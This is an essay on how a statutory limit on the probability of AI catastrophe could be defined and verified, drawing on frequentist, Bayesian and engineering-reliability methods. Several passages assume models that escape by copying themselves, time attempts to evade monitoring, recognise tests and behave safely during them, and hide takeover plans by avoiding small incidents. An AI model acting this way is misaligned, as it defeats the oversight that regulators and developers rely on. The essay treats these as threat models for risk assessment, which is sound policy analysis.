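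Lewis later argued that chances are the probabilities implied by whichever summary of the universe's history best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what actually happens. This helps explain how rare cases can have chances. Even if the universe contained only one atom of some element, that atom could have a chance of decaying, because a general law covering many kinds of atom would give a decay probability for its atomic number.

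Lewis thought that chances between 0 and 1 could not exist in a deterministic world, which would make his account hard to apply to software. *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance* (Loewer 2004) argues that the best theory may also assign probabilities to starting conditions, as the physics of heat does, so determinism may not rule out such chances. A bigger obstacle is that an AI system would resemble the lone atom only if there were a law that gave its rate of catastrophe from its abilities, training and safeguards, and that had already been shown to work for many other systems. Nobody has such a law. A chance of catastrophe may still exist in Lewis's sense, but a court could not use it.

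### The same weights, run a billion times

Frequencies may seem to suit an AI model much better than a man or a month. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, normally stay fixed until the company updates it, and the company may run the same weights billions of times, so each use is something like a toss of the same coin.

Defining probability as frequency works for many harms. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in 30 out of a million conversations, a regulator could limit that frequency. It will change as users ask different things, but insurers also deal with changing populations. Stuart Russell's example of a system that passes itself off as human once a month also fits this definition, since the harm can recur without preventing people from counting later cases.

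A harm that needs to happen only once requires a further calculation. If each use independently has a probability *q* of starting a catastrophe, the probability of at least one in *N* uses is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

With a billion uses a month, a *q* of one in a billion gives a 63 percent monthly chance of catastrophe. Keeping that chance below 1 percent would require a *q* of about one in 100 billion.

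Uses of a deployed model are not independent, because every copy has the same weights. Suppose training left a model with a tendency to seize control of computers once it has access to enough of them. A billion conversations without that access would reveal nothing about the tendency, and once the access came, thousands of copies might act at once. Whether the model has this tendency was settled in training, which happened only once. To get a frequency, the company would have to train the model again many times from different random starting values and count how many of the resulting models had the tendency. This is possible in principle, and affordable for small models, but it would measure how often the training method produces dangerous models. It would not give a frequency for the model on sale, which either has the tendency or lacks it.

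### How engineers handle one-off structures

Engineers would find much of this discussion too pessimistic, because they routinely calculate failure frequencies for one-of-a-kind dams and chemical plants. They divide each structure into parts that exist in large numbers, such as pumps, valves and switches, and combine the parts' failure rates according to how it works.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in ten years, and a disaster follows if both of its emergency pumps then fail to start. Records from thousands of similar pumps show one failure in a thousand starts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail to start once in a million attempts, so the disaster has a frequency of once in ten million years. Nobody has observed that frequency directly, but each number used to calculate it comes from a real series of events. The disaster's probability is like the chance for Lewis's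 lone atom, which comes from a law tested on other atoms.

The weak point is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If 5 percent of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a badly written maintenance manual, the chance that both fail rises to about 51 in a million. The disaster then becomes roughly fifty times more frequent, at about one in 200,000 a year, although each pump is as reliable as before.

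The same method could let a frequentist put an upper bound on the risk from AI. Suppose that a model performs a million tasks a month and tries to copy itself to an outside server once in every 100,000. Monitoring software misses one attempt in a hundred, and security staff fail to stop one in ten of those it misses. On average, that makes 0.01 successful escapes a month. Nobody can measure how often an escape would lead to a permanent takeover, but we can get an upper bound by assuming that it always would. The chance of takeover by this route is therefore at most about 1 percent a month, which is around the AI Futures Project's limit. Getting down to Russell's limit would be far harder.

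This bound covers the whole danger only if three conditions hold. First, every route to catastrophe must pass through steps that someone has identified and measured. A model that persuaded its own company to give it power, for example, would not need to escape. Second, the steps must fail independently, or the engineers must know how the failures are connected. This is harder with AI than with pumps, because a capable model might make its attempts exactly when monitoring is weakest. Third, the measured rates must hold in real use. Unlike a pump, a model that could plan a takeover might well recognise a test and behave safely during it, in which case its test record would be a frequency from the wrong reference class.

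## How much event-free experience would show that the limit is met?

Suppose the statute names a reference class, so that every deployment in it has the same rate of catastrophe, and an inspector only has to find out whether that rate is below the limit. No catastrophe has happened so far, and a company will offer this as evidence that it complies. The inspector has to decide how long a period without a catastrophe is enough to show that the limit is met.

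Let *p* be the limit and *n* the number of deployments that have passed without a catastrophe. If the true rate were exactly *p* and the deployments were independent, a record this clean would have a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n*. An inspector who wants 95 percent confidence requires that probability to be at most 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, *n* must be at least about 3/*p*.

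Showing that a limit of one in 10,000 per deployment is met therefore takes about 30,000 comparable deployments without a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's limit of 1 percent per company-month would take 299 company-months, or a little over eight years with three companies. The project's slowed transition contains only 90 company-months. If all 90 passed without a catastrophe, they would show only that the rate was below 3.3 percent per company-month. Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year would take about 300 million years.

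Here, 95 percent confidence means that a company at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. Passing doesn't make it 95 percent likely that a company is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the inspector believed before the test.

Under this test, an inspector also learns that the industry is too dangerous by waiting for the disaster that the law was supposed to prevent. If the true rate were 1 percent a month, there would be a 95 percent chance of a catastrophe within the 299 months. Drug trials also reveal harm by letting some of it happen, but they expose a limited number of volunteers.

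Companies that comply with the limit would often fail this test too. At a true rate of 0.5 percent a month, half the limit, they would have a 78 percent chance of causing a catastrophe before the 299 months are over. To have a 95 percent chance of finishing the test, they would need a rate about 1/58 of the limit.

All this generously assumes that every month carries the same risk. If most of the danger comes in the last three months of the transition, as in Li Gan's main scenario, an event-free record from the first fifteen months would cover only the safer period.

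### Why testing could not certify critical software

Engineers met the same problem when they began using computers to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system exactly at that limit fails on average once in ten billion hours. Seeing a single failure would take, on average, about 1.1 million years with one copy on test or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate.

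Butler and Finelli give software a failure rate even though a program does not wear out and any fault in it has been there since somebody wrote it. The rate comes from the inputs, which arrive in an unpredictable order and occasionally include one that the program handles wrongly. An AI model with fixed weights is similar in this respect.

To shorten testing, engineers can use a "reliability growth" model, in which they fix each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli applied this to six programs from an earlier experiment and found that, even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. The target was the aircraft requirement, which at ten inputs a second is about three failures in 10^15 inputs. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after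 the first fix and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. To meet the requirement, its programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini came to much the same view in the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They explain that progress slows down because frequent faults show up first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no bound on how bad it may be. To be confident that a fix has not made things worse, engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

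AI companies replace their models every few months, and an inspector can count the old model's months without an event toward the new model's record only if the two are alike in whatever matters for safety. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system. Traditional engineers can rely more on old records because they change a trusted design in small steps. A model that can do something none of its predecessors could do is a large step, probably toward the capabilities that worry people.

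Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than testing. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A developer's good track record helps, but for someone with no prior opinion, ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will fall short. Combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them alone, but they judged that it would still be far weaker than one in a billion.

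Testing can still be useful in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which receives only one input a month could be tested to the same standard in 16 days, if each trial took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini describe a practical compromise in the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines never allowed anyone to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting a claim of that failure rate takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which is manageable for a simple shutdown system on a simulator. The designers then had to get any further safety from separate equipment.

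In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stand by their earlier basic message but deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

For an AI catastrophe, a simulator would have to reproduce a month of a company's operations, including its employees, users, rivals and anyone trying to steal the model. Nobody knows how to run such a simulation in a tenth of a second, or how to tell whether it responds as the real world would.

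### One in a billion per flight hour

The aviation regulator nevertheless certifies aircraft under a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. It can do so because it applies the limit to only some parts of the aircraft.

The figure of one in a billion per flight hour dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each an equal share, which is one in a billion. The AI Futures Project therefore compared the risk from a whole company with aviation's allowance for a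 single type of failure, which was a hundredth of the allowance for all of an aircraft's systems.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the legal rule, which requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and defines this as not expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. The figure of one in a billion appears in guidance that has no force of law, not in the rule itself.

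For hardware, engineers usually show that they meet the figure with a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from the catastrophe to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. They combine the components' failure rates, as with the two emergency pumps. In one FAA example, a part may be broken without anyone noticing for a thousandth of the time, and a second part fails once in a million flight hours. If the failures are independent, both parts are out of action once in a billion flight hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, the second part would fail about three times a year, so its failure rate is easy to measure.

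The FAA doesn't rely on this arithmetic alone. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability. Meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In its guidance, the FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors, and it excludes sabotage from the outside events that an analysis must cover. These gaps would matter if the method were applied to AI, because human error and deliberate attack are two of the main things people worry about.

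The FAA treats software differently. It accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system might be in. Developers may instead use "development assurance", a planned programme of work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous the work has to be. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the industry standard DO-178 as an acceptable method of development assurance.

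The people who drafted an early version of that standard had hoped to include numerical requirements for software errors, but they explained, in a passage quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, that no existing method of estimating such errors was trustworthy enough for certification. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives nearly the same reason for offering no guidance on predicting software reliability from how a program was developed. The paper contrasts that standard with IEC 61508, a general standard for safety equipment, which recommends statistical testing for its most critical software while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to show that way.

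An inspector can check compliance with the software rules by confirming that a developer reviewed the requirements and ran the prescribed tests, but can't convert that work into a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini summed up the position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They acknowledged in 2011 that some people called this a caricature. Others used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend the standard, arguing that it would be pointless to demand a demonstration that nobody can give.

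The defenders have a good case for aircraft, because flying supplies evidence that testing could not. The FAA keeps the Concorde-era figures because experience in service has shown that the resulting level of safety is acceptable. Aviation can gather this evidence because flying can continue after an accident. A regulator could require rigorous development work for AI and set one in 100 million as its aim, but confirming that the aim had been met would take 300 million years of event-free service.

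### A certificate for neural networks

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes bringing a measured failure rate back into certification. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, which is the range of input variation the certificate covers. The developer then estimates the failure rate with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't require access to the model's internals. The system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the authority's limit. This separates the political choice of a limit from the measurement, and in principle another tester can repeat the measurement and overturn the certificate.

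To use RoMA, a tester starts with one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many copies with small random changes. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard rescaling, the fitted curve gives the probability that a wrong answer's score will cross a chosen threshold. In gRoMA, the tester repeats this for a random sample of pictures from one category, averages the results, and calculates how far this average could be from the true average for the category.

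The method works well in cases where its estimates can be checked. Levy and Perl report that, for small networks of 300 neurons built to help aircraft avoid collisions, the estimates were within 1 percent of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes. The exact counting method took hours and did not finish within the time limit on slightly larger networks. In another comparison, on text with random typing errors, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true value even though the scores were not normally distributed.

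But an error of 0.17 percentage points, which hardly matters when a system fails 6 percent of the time, is 1.7 million times as large as a probability of one in a billion. Estimates of small probabilities also depend much more on the assumed shape of the curve. For a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a test on a few thousand scores can't show whether the curve still fits that far out. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee fails when the scores are not normal, as often happened with the typing errors. They suggest redefining the input domain until the scores fit a normal distribution, but the guarantee then applies to a different set of inputs.

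Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic emergency braking system. The authority allows one failure in a billion operating hours and divides this allowance among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. The example shows how the paperwork would fit together, but they do not report a measured failure rate for any braking system. They also compare an hourly limit with a failure rate per altered image. If failures were independent, one failure in a billion images at ten images a second would mean about 36,000 failures in a billion hours, rather than the one allowed.

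The number of samples is another obstacle. For its margin of error, gRoMA relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. The probability that the average of *n* scores misses the true average by *t* or more is at most 2 exp(−2*nt*²). Setting this to 5 percent gives

*n* = ln 40 / (2*t*²).

For a margin of one in 10,000, *n* is about 184 million pictures, and the tester must make many altered copies of each. The zero-event bound needed only 30,000 trials for the same figure because it applies only when no trial fails, whereas Hoeffding's inequality also has to cover systems that fail half the time. Dividing the margin by ten multiplies *n* by 100, so a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence requires about 2.6 quintillion pictures, which would take 84 years at a billion pictures a second.

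A regulator could still usefully apply this method to ordinary misclassification. A braking system encounters millions of pedestrians, its mistakes can be counted, and testing it against a limit of one in a thousand would take only about 1.8 million pictures. A catastrophe caused by a general-purpose AI system differs from such mistakes in ways that more samples would not address.

Levy and Perl say that a certificate becomes invalid if the conditions of use drift from those in the test. People constantly give a general-purpose model new tasks, tools and kinds of access, so its certificate might lapse within weeks.

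Attackers cause a different problem. RoMA estimates how often random changes produce a failure, and its designers exclude deliberate attacks. If one input in a billion makes a model help with a biological weapon, ordinary users will almost never come across it, but someone who finds it can use it every time and tell others. The failure rate under random testing may therefore be accurate and still be a very poor measure of the risk. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness even without an attacker.

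Finally, a more capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, which a pedestrian detector cannot do. The statistical bound would then be correct for the test conditions, but the inspector would have no statistical way to extend it to real use.

### Counting near misses

Safety engineers usually count the smaller, far more common events that come before a disaster. An AI regulator could do the same by requiring companies to report every time a model gets past one of its safeguards, and then estimating how often such a breach would end in catastrophe. If there are *r* breaches a month and each has a probability *c* of causing a catastrophe, the monthly rate of catastrophe is *r* × *c*.

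If 60 breaches occur in 100 company-months and staff stop every one, the breach rate is 0.6 a month. The zero-event bound for 60 breaches without a catastrophe puts *c* below about 4.9 percent, so the rate of catastrophe is below about 2.9 percent a month. The 100 months without a catastrophe would have given a bound of about 3 percent on their own. Counting the near misses adds almost nothing because their number cancels out when the breach rate, 60/100, is multiplied by the approximate bound on *c*, 3/60, to give 3/100.

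They become useful if the company can measure *c* in some other way. Suppose it runs 3,000 realistic drills in which a specialist team imitates an escaping model, and staff stop every attempt. This puts *c* below 0.1 percent and the rate of catastrophe below about 0.06 percent a month, well within the AI Futures Project's limit. That many drills would be expensive but possible, whereas showing the same thing with the zero-event bound would take about 5,000 event-free company-months. Aviation uses essentially the same method, multiplying two observable rates to estimate a third that can't be observed directly.

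The result holds only if the specialists in the drills are at least as hard to stop as the model, which becomes less plausible as models improve. Both figures also have to remain valid for the next model, and the company has to know about its breaches. The breaches most likely to escalate are presumably those that nobody noticed, and these are missing from the record. A law that counted reported breaches against a company would also give its staff a reason to look less hard for breaches.

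If the company calculates *c* by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, it needs to know that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli show how hard this is to establish. Suppose each of several programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would think the system about a thousand times safer than it was. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of the same program each ran on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. An AI company that uses one language model to monitor another should expect something similar, especially if the two learned from much the same data.

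Another approach is to plot the frequency of incidents against their severity and extend the curve from breaches that cost thousands of dollars to ones that cost billions, and from there to extinction. This assumes that large disasters have the same causes as small ones. That may be reasonable for accidental damage by AI agents, where a bigger accident is often the same mistake made by an agent with more access. The assumption is much harder to defend for a takeover, because an AI planning one might avoid small incidents so as not to attract attention. Butler and Finelli's objection to extending reliability trends also applies, since a statistical model that is accurate where failures are common may be wrong where they are rare, and no feasible experiment would reveal the error.

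Near misses are also less help in proving that a company is over the limit than in proving that it complies. To show compliance, the company can assume the worst about *c*, since its bound will still hold if the real probability is lower. An inspector trying to show that the company is over the limit needs a figure that *c* is certainly above, and breaches that staff have always stopped cannot supply one. If the company had 60 breaches a month instead of 0.6, the inspector would have good reason to be alarmed, but could not show from those breaches alone that the monthly chance of catastrophe was above 1 percent.

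## If probability means degree of belief, whose belief does the law limit?

On the Bayesian reading, the probability of a catastrophe in a given company-month is an assessor's degree of belief that one will occur. This avoids the frequentist's need for a series of similar months, but it means the number describes the assessor's opinion of the system. Two assessors can see the same evidence, make no mistakes and still hold different probabilities, so a statute would have to name the assessor whose probability counts.

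### Bets that have to add up

Nobody can observe a degree of belief directly, so the founders of this reading measured it through choices. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets. Someone who considers 30 lire the fair price of a bet that pays 100 lire if an event happens, and who would take either side at that price, has a probability of 0.30 for that event. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached much the same idea in 1926.

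De Finetti then treats prices as a mistake if they let a rival profit whatever the result. His example has three possible results, a win, a draw and a loss, and a bet on each that pays 100 lire if it is right. At prices of 40, 20 and 30 lire, a rival can buy all three bets for 90 lire and is sure to collect 100. At prices of 50, 20 and 40, the rival can sell all three for 110 lire and pay out only 100. The rival has no sure profit only when the prices add up to 100.

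A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Credences are coherent if they don't expose their holder to a Dutch book, which is true exactly when they obey the laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayesians in de Finetti's tradition accept no rational constraint beyond coherence and revision by Bayes' rule. De Finetti compares this to logic. Someone who believes that Socrates is a tree and that trees are snakes must conclude that Socrates is a snake, but he alone is responsible for the premises.

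An inspector could fault an assessor as incoherent for putting the probability of AI takeover at 3 percent and that of any catastrophe, including takeover, at 2 percent. But two assessors can both be coherent even if one puts the probability of catastrophe at 50 percent and the other at one in a billion.

Measuring belief by bets in lire assumes that each extra lira is worth the same to the bettor. The American statistician Leonard Savage removed this assumption in 1954 by deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. Utilities are numbers that measure how much a person values each outcome. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces his theory to Ramsey and de Finetti, who had derived probabilities from coherent betting, and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had shown that a person whose preferences follow certain axioms acts as if maximizing utility.

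The Bayesian reading also covers facts that are already settled. The blog post *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* quotes a 1974 preface in which de Finetti writes that it makes no difference whether the uncertainty concerns an unforeseeable future or an unnoticed past. This is useful for AI because training has already settled whether a particular model has a tendency to seize computers. A frequentist can assign that only a probability of 0 or 1, but a Bayesian assessor can put it at 5 percent and revise the figure after each test.

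### A bet nobody can collect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Because no one could spend the winnings, a person who cares only about the payout should pay nothing for such a bet, however likely they think it is to win. The betting definition would then put their probability that the world will end at zero.

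Extinction is an extreme case of a problem that the economist Robert Aumann raised in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987). *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through several versions of it. In one, a surgeon thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving an operation, but no sum of money will matter to him if she dies. He will therefore bet only on her survival, and an observer who infers his beliefs from his bets will conclude that he thinks her death is impossible.

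Savage replied by redescribing the prizes so that "$50 and the operation has failed" is a different outcome from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that people would then need preferences about impossible options, such as one that delivers a successful operation even when the operation fails. The decision theorists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler give a better reply. They ask the husband to choose between imaginary lotteries that fix the chance of his wife's death as well as the prizes. His own beliefs do not affect these choices, so the choices show only how much he values each outcome, and an observer can then compare them with his actual bets to infer what he believes. If no prize would matter to him after his wife's death, his lottery choices show this, and the observer then has reason not to treat his bets as evidence that he thinks her death is impossible. But as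 Baccelli concedes, the lotteries cannot show how likely he does think her death is, because any probability below 1 would fit his choices.

A regulator is in a better position than Mr. Smith, who cannot affect the operation, because a regulator can stop a deployment. A regulator could be offered a hypothetical swap of this month's AI risk for a lottery with a known chance of causing extinction. If the regulator would accept the swap at one in 10,000 but refuse it at one in 1,000, their credence is between those two figures. It doesn't matter how bad the regulator thinks extinction would be, since both gambles have the same worst outcome. But nobody can run that lottery, so the inspector would have to rely on what the regulator says about an imaginary choice, and it would be simpler to ask for the probability.

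People can collect on bets about lesser outcomes, such as a company losing the ability to turn off its own data centre, which the AI Futures Project treats as an early marker of takeover. Someone would still have to judge the chance that this leads to extinction. Someone who fears extinction can also bet on it by borrowing money now and repaying it with a premium if the world survives. On a one-year loan of $1 million, a 1 percent chance of extinction justifies a premium of about $10,000. Russell's figure of one in 100 million justifies a premium of one cent, too small to distinguish from ordinary interest.

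An assessor can have a credence that no bet would reveal, but in practice a court would have no independent way to check whether the assessor believed the number in a report.

### Twenty deployments and no catastrophe

Evidence might be expected to pull the assessors together. Suppose 20 comparable deployments have ended without a catastrophe, and every assessor thinks that there is some fixed but unknown rate of catastrophe per deployment. Each assessor's opinion before the first deployment is a prior, which statisticians often write as a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the possible rates with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, that work like imaginary experience, with *a* catastrophes and *b* safe deployments. Bayes' rule simply adds the real cases to the imaginary ones. After *n* safe deployments and no catastrophe, the probability that the next one ends in catastrophe is

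*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The uniform prior assigns equal plausibility to every rate from 0 to 1 and gives the same answer as Laplace's rule of succession, an early formula for predicting the next case from a run of identical ones. Jeffreys' prior follows from requiring that the result not depend on the scale used to express the rate. A third assessor might start out thinking catastrophes very unlikely.

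| Prior | Before any deployment | After 20 safe deployments | After 20 safe ones and a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 50% | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| Jeffreys (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5) | 50% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| Optimist (*a* = 0.01, *b* = 1) | 0.99% | 0.05% | 4.6% |

Under a limit of 1 percent per deployment, the first two assessors find a breach after 20 safe deployments. The optimist finds that the company complies, and would have found the same before anyone had deployed anything. All three have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same record. A company that could choose its own prior could report any figure it liked by making *a* small enough. (An assessor could also refuse to choose and report a range of priors, but then there is no single number to compare with the limit.)

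The standard Bayesian reply to such worries is that people who start with different priors will almost certainly come to agree if they keep receiving the same evidence. Mathematicians have proved this under certain conditions, the main one being that nobody has given zero probability to something that others think possible.

These theorems are true, but they help little when no catastrophes occur. After 20 safe deployments, the uniform assessor's figure is about 95 times the optimist's. After a million, it would be about 100 times as large, because the ratio approaches that of their values of *a*. Both figures approach zero, so the two assessors would eventually agree that the company was below any given limit. The uniform assessor would get below 1 percent after 99 safe deployments, but would need about 100 million to get below one in 100 million, nearly as long a wait as the frequentist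 inspector's. A single catastrophe cuts the gap between the two assessors from a factor of 95 to less than 2, as the last column shows.

Assessors also have other evidence, such as safety tests and studies of how models work, but this evidence brings their opinions together only if they roughly agree on what it means. When a model passes a test, an assessor who trusts the test will become much less worried, while one who suspects that the model recognized the test will hardly change their mind, and neither has violated Bayes' rule.

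### Attempts at a less personal number

Some philosophers and statisticians have tried to find a single credence that the evidence justifies, whoever is looking at it. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing, from all the probability distributions that fit what an assessor knows, the one with the greatest entropy, which is

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability, so the rule avoids favoring any outcome without evidence. With no information at all, every outcome gets the same share. An assessor who distinguishes only catastrophe from no catastrophe would then start at 50 percent. Another, who distinguishes a quiet month, a minor incident and a catastrophe, would start at 33 percent.

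Quantities that vary continuously create a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If every side length is equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is one half. If every face area is equally likely, the chance is one quarter, and if every volume is equally likely, one eighth. The same thing happens if an assessor knows only that the monthly rate of catastrophe lies between one in a million and 1. Spreading belief evenly over the rates gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe next month, but spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude gives about 7 percent.

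Jaynes tried to fix this by requiring an assessor to assign the same probabilities in any two problems where they have the same knowledge. For some problems, this requirement gives a single answer. For an unknown rate of success or failure, it led him in 1968 to a prior that corresponds to setting both *a* and *b* to zero. The formula then gives a probability of zero after one safe deployment, which no reasonable regulator would accept. Three attempts to represent ignorance therefore give 4.5 percent, 2.4 percent and zero after the same 20 deployments.

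The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that logic determines how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Frank Ramsey answered that he could not perceive these logical relations and that other people disagreed about them. According to *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief* (2006), hardly anyone now defends a view like Keynes's.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the most systematic attempt to work out such a logic. In his later system, if *s*ⱼ of the first *s* cases were of a certain kind, and there are *k* possible kinds, the probability that the next case is of that kind is

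(*s*ⱼ + *λ*/*k*) / (*s* + *λ*).

A higher *λ* makes the assessor slower to learn from experience. With three kinds of outcome and 20 deployments without a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe in the next deployment is 0.5 percent if *λ* is 0.3, 4.3 percent if it is 3, and 20 percent if it is 30. Carnap's approach still has defenders, but he came to allow a range of values for *λ*, so a legislature that adopted his formula would have to pick one.

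Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, defends a version that drops the claim that these relations belong to logic. He holds that we can sensibly ask how probable a hypothesis is on present evidence without asking what anyone believes. The evidence might count strongly against a hypothesis even if everyone is irrationally certain of it. This kind of probability is probably closest to what a legislator would mean by "the probability of catastrophe". A court could then find that a company was wrong about its own system, even if everyone there sincerely believed the risk was low.

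Williamson's evidential probability, however, starts from a measure of how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation, and he argues that we should resist demands for an operational definition. That may be good advice in philosophy, where a vague concept can become clearer with use, but an inspector needs an operational definition. Two inspectors trying to estimate the evidential probability could still arrive at 0.2 percent and 5 percent, and Williamson gives them no procedure for determining which is closer.

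### Averaging the assessors

If no argument can settle which assessor is right, the law could combine their numbers, as the AI Futures Project suggests. Suppose three assessors put the probability of catastrophe at one in 100,000, one in 1,000 and one in 10. Their arithmetic mean is

(0.00001 + 0.001 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 3.4 percent.

Their geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is 0.1 percent. Rescaling the pooled probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe so that they add up to 1 hardly changes this. The company therefore exceeds a 1 percent limit under the first formula but is well below it under the second.

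The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried assessor. With three assessors and a limit of 1 percent, anyone who says more than 3 percent can block deployment whatever the others think. The geometric mean gives similar power to the least worried assessor. If the assessor at one in 100,000 moved to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to about one in 20,000, and an estimate of zero from any assessor would make it zero.

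A large technical literature debates which formula is better, and each has a property that would be hard to defend in court. With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether the panel averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the system passes a test, and all three assessors agree that a pass is 3.5 times as probable if no catastrophe is coming as it is if one is. If the panel applies Bayes' rule to its average of 3.4 percent, it gets 0.99 percent and the company complies. If each assessor applies the rule first and the panel then averages the results, it gets 1.04 percent and the company is in breach.

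The geometric mean avoids this problem, but its result can depend on how the panel divides up the outcomes. For example, one assessor might put takeover at 2 percent and catastrophic misuse at 0.01 percent, while a second reverses the two figures. Both think the total risk is 2.01 percent, about twice the limit. If the panel takes the geometric mean for takeover, misuse and no catastrophe separately, then rescales the results to add up to 1, the total risk comes out at 0.29 percent, and the panel would certify a company that both assessors believed to be in breach.

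A statute could make the result definite by fixing the pooling formula, the list of outcomes and the order of the steps, but the result would then depend partly on those drafting choices. The choices will seldom matter when the assessors agree to within a factor of two or three, though in those cases a sophisticated pooling rule is unnecessary.

### The company, the regulator or a panel

The company knows its own system best, which is an argument for limiting the company's credence. A prosecutor might prove a breach, for example with internal messages in which managers gave a much higher figure than they reported. But a sincerely optimistic company would comply with any limit, and a company already below the limit would have a reason not to investigate further.

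Suppose a company thinks there is a 0.5 percent chance that its model has a hidden tendency that would cause a catastrophe. A new test catches 80 percent of the models that have the tendency and gives a false alarm for 2 percent of those that lack it. If the test raises an alarm, Bayes' rule raises the company's credence to about 17 percent. If it doesn't, the credence falls to about 0.1 percent. Under a limit of 1 percent, the company complies before the test and can lose its permission only by running it. The public would want the test run, so the law would have to prescribe which tests to run as well as the limit.

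A regulator could demand the test and would not profit from the deployment. But if the law limits the regulator's credence, a company cannot work out in advance whether it will comply, because that depends partly on an official's prior. A new agency head with a more pessimistic prior could make a lawful deployment unlawful without any new evidence. A court could review whether the official had considered the evidence and given reasons, but it could hardly correct the number without using its own prior.

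In practice, such a limit would require the regulator to be satisfied that the system is safe enough, and the number would specify how confident the regulator must be. The number would still matter, because an official who privately puts the risk at 2 percent would have a legal duty to refuse permission under a limit of 1 percent, even if the government wanted the system deployed.

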